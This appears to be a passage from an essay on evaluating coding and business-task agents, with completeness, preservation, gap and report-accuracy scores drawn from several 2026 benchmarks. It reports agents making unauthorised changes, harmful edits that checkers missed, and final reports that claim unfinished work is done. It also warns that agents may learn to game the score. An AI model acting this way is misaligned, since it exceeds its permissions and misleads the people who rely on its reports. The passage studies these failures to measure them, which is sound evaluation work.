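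In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to replace a two-step procedure in k6, a tool for testing websites under load, and delete the old code. It added the new function but left the old ones beside it. Refactoring tasks like this probably exaggerate the advantage of a checklist over tests, because the code's behaviour is supposed to stay the same, which leaves tests less to detect. For ordinary repairs, a checklist item should be scored by judgement only where no program can check it.

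### Testing the checks

Evaluators should test the checks before any agent attempts the task. The unchanged program should fail every check for a required change and pass every check for protected behaviour. The reference patch should pass both kinds of check. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the original code fails their revised tests and the developers' solution passes them. Raghavendra and colleagues had an expert write a solution that passes every check.

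Correct patches that differ from the reference patch should also pass the checks. To test this, programmers who haven't seen the reference patch could write two or three patches from the request and the list. If a patch that reviewers consider sound fails a check, the check is probably tied to one way of doing the repair.

The last trial uses patches that are wrong in a known way. For each item, someone takes a complete repair, undoes only the part that fixes that item, and confirms that only the matching check fails. This takes some work in the shop's code, because one edit to the shared function corrects five outputs at once. To test the refund check alone, a programmer would have to make refunds bypass the corrected function. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a benchmark about database accidents, uses a similar safeguard. Before the experiment, it deliberately damaged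 each type of database and required its scoring program to detect the damage.

If a reference patch fails some of the checks, the list isn't necessarily faulty. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had one model write a weighted checklist for each task in SWE-bench Verified and a second model apply it. The developers' patches met 81% of the weighted criteria on average. Only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, and 47 scored below half. A failed criterion could mean that the task never required it, that the developers' patch fell short or that the judge made a mistake, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. For a completeness score, a person would have to determine the cause of each failure before keeping that criterion on the list.

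### What the agent should know

The agent should receive only the owner's complaint, so that it has to find the consequences itself. A second version of the request can name the consequences, as in the training comparison, to show which of the missing changes the agent can make.

Withholding the list is fair only if the agent could have worked out what is on it. The shop's agent would need a copy of the database and some description of what the accounting program accepts. Evaluation designers should record which file, table or document would let the agent work out each item, and drop any item for which they can't name one.

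Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which agents could read and edit up to 20 related repositories besides those that needed changes, and had to work out which ones to change. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 42.5% of the tasks, though it completed at least one repository in 83% of them. In one task, three versions of an error-reporting library, written in Go, Python and Ruby, all needed the same feature, but the agent changed only the Go version.

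The researchers read the records of its 69 failures to see where the work had stopped. In 38%, the agent never recognised that some repository needed a change, or decided wrongly that it didn't. In 3%, it recognised the need but didn't deliver the change. In the remaining 59%, it edited every repository that needed work but still got something wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Claude Code, the most common failure was recognising the need but not delivering the change, at 52%. A completeness score would count all of these as missing changes, so explaining a low score still requires reading the records of the runs.

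### The scores

Suppose a repair has $n$ required changes and $m$ protected behaviours. Let $c_j(p)$ be 1 if patch $p$ makes required change $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s_k(p)$ be 1 if the patch preserves behaviour $k$. The completeness score $C$ and the preservation score $S$ are

$$C(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j(p) \qquad\qquad S(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k(p)$$

The shop's repair has six required changes and two protected behaviours. The table also shows a pooled score, which counts all eight points together.

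| Patch | Shop's two tests | Completeness | Preservation | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | fail | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
| A: invoice page only | pass | 1 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 |
| B: stored totals still wrong | pass | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 |
| C: export format broken | pass | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Complete repair | pass | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 |

Pooling gives a quarter of the points to an agent that does nothing. It also gives patches B and C the same score, whereas separate scores show that B is unfinished and C has broken something.

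The distortion would be worse in a real benchmark. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 2,815 fail-to-pass tests and 22,139 pass-to-pass tests, so an agent that never touched the code would pass 89% of all the tests. They report the two kinds separately, which avoids this distortion. The best agent passed all the fail-to-pass tests in 66% of the repositories and all the pass-to-pass tests in 91%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best record on regressions, passing all the pass-to-pass tests in 96% of the repositories, but it completed the new behaviour in only 17%. Neither number means much without the other, because an agent that changes little will also cause few regressions.

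The checklists by Gerek and colleagues give another reason not to pool scores. One of their four groups of criteria covers damage, such as weakened tests or unrelated edits. These criteria ranked a patch that passes the benchmark's tests above one that fails them 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each of the other three groups did so 76% to 77% of the time. A patch can avoid doing damage without fixing anything, so the damage criteria mostly add points that good and bad patches both earn.

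The completeness score depends on how finely the list divides the work. One edit to the shared function earns patch B five of the six points. If the five outputs formed one group and the stored totals another, and the score were the average of the two groups, A would score 10%, B 50% and C 100%. The order would stay the same, but B would no longer look nearly finished. Evaluators should therefore decide how to divide the work before they see any patches, and publish the result for each item. When averaging over many bugs, they should give each bug equal weight. Otherwise, a bug with 26 scattered edits would count for more than a dozen small bugs.

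A third number compares completeness with what the visible checks report. If $V(p)$ is 1 for a patch that passes them, the gap is

$$G(p) = V(p) - C(p)$$

Patch A has a gap of 83 points, B has 17 and C has none. The average should include only patches that pass the visible checks, because a rejected patch that made half the changes would have a gap of −50 and offset another patch's omissions. The gap resembles the one in *SpecBench*, whose hidden tests mainly combine features. The gap can't replace the preservation score, as patch C shows.

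The final score is for the agent's report. It is the share of missing changes and broken behaviours that the report names:

$$D(p) = \frac{\text{faults left by the patch that the report names}}{\text{faults left by the patch}}$$

Patch A leaves five faults, so an agent that reported the problems with refunds and old orders would score 2 out of 5. Patch B leaves one fault, so an agent that reported the old totals would score 1 out of 1. The score doesn't apply to a complete repair, which leaves no faults to report. An agent could earn full marks by warning that everything might still be wrong, so the evaluation should also count how many of the faults the agent names are real.

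Parts of this already exist. The database benchmark scores the accuracy of the agent's report separately and never accepts the report as evidence of what happened to the data. For test-writing tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues require agents to list every test they added, and a model judges whether the list is accurate. Most models did well at listing their tests. But they only had to report changes they had just made, and an agent may never have noticed the refunds.

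### Needless edits and unusual repairs

A completeness score gives an agent a reason to change anything that might be on the list. The preservation score discourages this only where somebody thought to write a check. A stronger approach lists what the agent may change and counts any other change as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. If $W$ is the set of changes an agent made and $A$ is the set it had permission to make, the damage is $W \setminus A$, the changes it made without permission. An agent asked to answer a customer's e-mail, for example, has no permission to comment on the related internal ticket.

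Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made an unauthorised change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question and any change counted as a violation. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%.

The program's outputs are easier to compare than its code, because nobody can list every line that a good repair might change. The evaluation could replay the same month of orders with the old program and the repaired one, then compare every table, file and message. Any difference that isn't on the list is either damage or a consequence that the list should have included. The comparison has to cover every output because damage often lies outside what a task's own check covers. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes 20 harmful runs on a task about change requests. In 18 of them, the agent left the status field alone but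 altered something else, such as the description, and the original checker marked all 18 as successes.

The opposite risk is penalising a correct repair because it doesn't look like the developers' repair. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's patches with the developers' on 1,083 tasks the model had solved. The model's patches tended to be larger than the developers' on one benchmark of new features and smaller on another, so neither a patch's size nor the number of files it shares with the developers' patch is a safe measure of completeness.

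Judged checklists can favour solutions that resemble the reference, even when their designers try to prevent it. Gerek and colleagues told their model to write only criteria that any correct patch could meet. The resulting scores ranked passing patches above failing ones 87% of the time when the passing patch resembled the reference, and 76% of the time when it was written differently.

### Judges' mistakes

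Models that judge patches are fairly consistent when they use the same checklist. When Gerek and colleagues had 400 patches judged five times each, 4.8% of the individual verdicts varied. Writing a new checklist for the same task had a larger effect, shifting a patch's score by about 11 points on average. All patches for a bug should therefore be scored with the same checklist.

The judge's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. About 18% of patches that failed the benchmark's tests scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Some of those patches may have been nearly complete, or the tests may have been wrong, but the judge was also limited to the request, the diff and the checklist, and couldn't open the rest of the code. On a six-item checklist, one wrong verdict changes the completeness score by 17 points.

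The deliberately incomplete patches offer a way to measure these mistakes, since their authors know exactly what each one lacks. Let $f$ be the share of missing changes that the judge marks as made, and $g$ the share of completed changes that it marks as missing. An estimate of the true average is then

$$\hat{C} = \frac{C_{\text{judged}} - f}{1 - f - g}$$

If the judge overlooks 20% of omissions and wrongly reports 5% of completed changes as missing, an agent with a true completeness of 50% would appear to score 57.5%, and the formula corrects this to 50%. The correction works only for averages over many patches. It also assumes that the judge errs as often on agents' patches as on the planted ones. The judge may err more often on agents' patches, because they usually come with a confident explanation, which the judge shouldn't see.

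### Cost

Judging a repair costs far less than the human time needed to prepare the tasks. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, writing a checklist cost a median of 25 cents, and applying it to a patch cost half a cent. Wang and colleagues began with 2,188 groups of related changes and had 192 usable tasks left after manual review and test runs. A checklist that also covers stored data and outside programs would take longer to prepare, because someone has to build a realistic database and a stand-in for each program that reads from it.

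A small benchmark could still be useful. If completeness varied between bugs with a standard deviation of 35 points, 50 bugs would be enough to measure an agent's average to within about 10 points. That would show whether agents typically make half of the required changes or nearly all of them, but it couldn't rank two similar agents. Developers of large systems could start with bugs from their own records, since they already know which of those repairs needed a second attempt.

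### The score as a target

Agents trained on the completeness score will eventually get good at scoring well, whether or not their repairs are more complete. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the wording of their checklists or to the projects they used, and encourage developers to keep the benchmark out of training and use it to measure progress. An agent trained on the shop's list might learn to search for callers and run a script over old data every time, even when the request is to change one page.

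Training on such checks can help. Surge's agent improved on outside benchmarks after training with credit for each requirement. But an evaluation needs bugs that weren't used in training, and preferably kinds of consequence that weren't used either. If training rewarded an agent for updating callers and manuals, testing how it handles stored data would show whether it had learned to look for consequences in general or only to check callers and manuals. Some of the test bugs should also have a narrow request and a correspondingly short list of checks.

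### Scoring human patches in the same way

A completeness score of 70% would be hard to interpret without knowing how programmers score. The reference patch can't be the comparison, because it was used to define the list and has to pass every check. Programmers who had no part in writing the list should receive the same complaint, the same access to the code and data, and a time limit. The evaluation should score the first patch they submit and count their written summaries towards the report score.

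Old bugs offer an easier way to compare agents with human developers. Where developers needed a second patch, their first can be scored against a list of the consequences that either patch addressed. For example, the first XFS patch would get credit for rejecting a count of one million but none for a count of three billion. If every bug came from a record of failed fixes, people would look worse than they are, so the sample should be chosen without regard to how the first fix turned out and should include bugs that nobody had to revisit.

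Human and agent patches should also go through the same kind of review. Scoring both before and after one round of comments would show how many omissions a reviewer catches in each case.

### A task outside coding

The same method works wherever a task leaves a record that a program can inspect. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to build a benchmark of 507 business tasks, including changes to orders, hotel bookings and insurance claims. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools that alter a database. Afterwards, a program compares the final state of the database with what the task required. The agent fails the task if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 of the tasks, the benchmark also checks the agent's last message, for example whether it matches what the agent did.

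In one type of task, an employee asks to join the onboarding courses they haven't taken yet. The agent has to check which courses the employee already has, add the others and leave the onboarding ticket open until the employee finishes them. If three courses were missing, the list would have three required changes and two protected conditions: no duplicate enrolments, and a ticket that stays open. An agent that added two of the courses and closed the ticket would score 2 out of 3 for completeness and 1 out of 2 for preservation. If it reported that the employee now had every course, it would score 0 out of 2 for the report, because it mentioned neither the missing course nor the closed ticket.

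The benchmark multiplies the results of all its checks, so it would record only a failure, the same result as for an agent that did nothing. But it also keeps the result of each check. Where the checks separate the required changes from the protected ones, anyone with those records could calculate both scores without running the agents again.

Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its attempts. It passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks, so a completeness score from a single run could mislead. Li and colleagues also used the pass/fail verdict as a training reward, which raised the success rate of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 51.7% to 60.8%. They measured the gain on their own benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the model became more thorough elsewhere.

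The list is easier to write for business tasks than for software repairs. Each of the five settings comes with a written policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words that covers much of what the agent must do and avoid, and the database has fewer than 250 rows. A shop's code has no such policy, and the faults that matter most may be in a program that the shop's developers have never seen.
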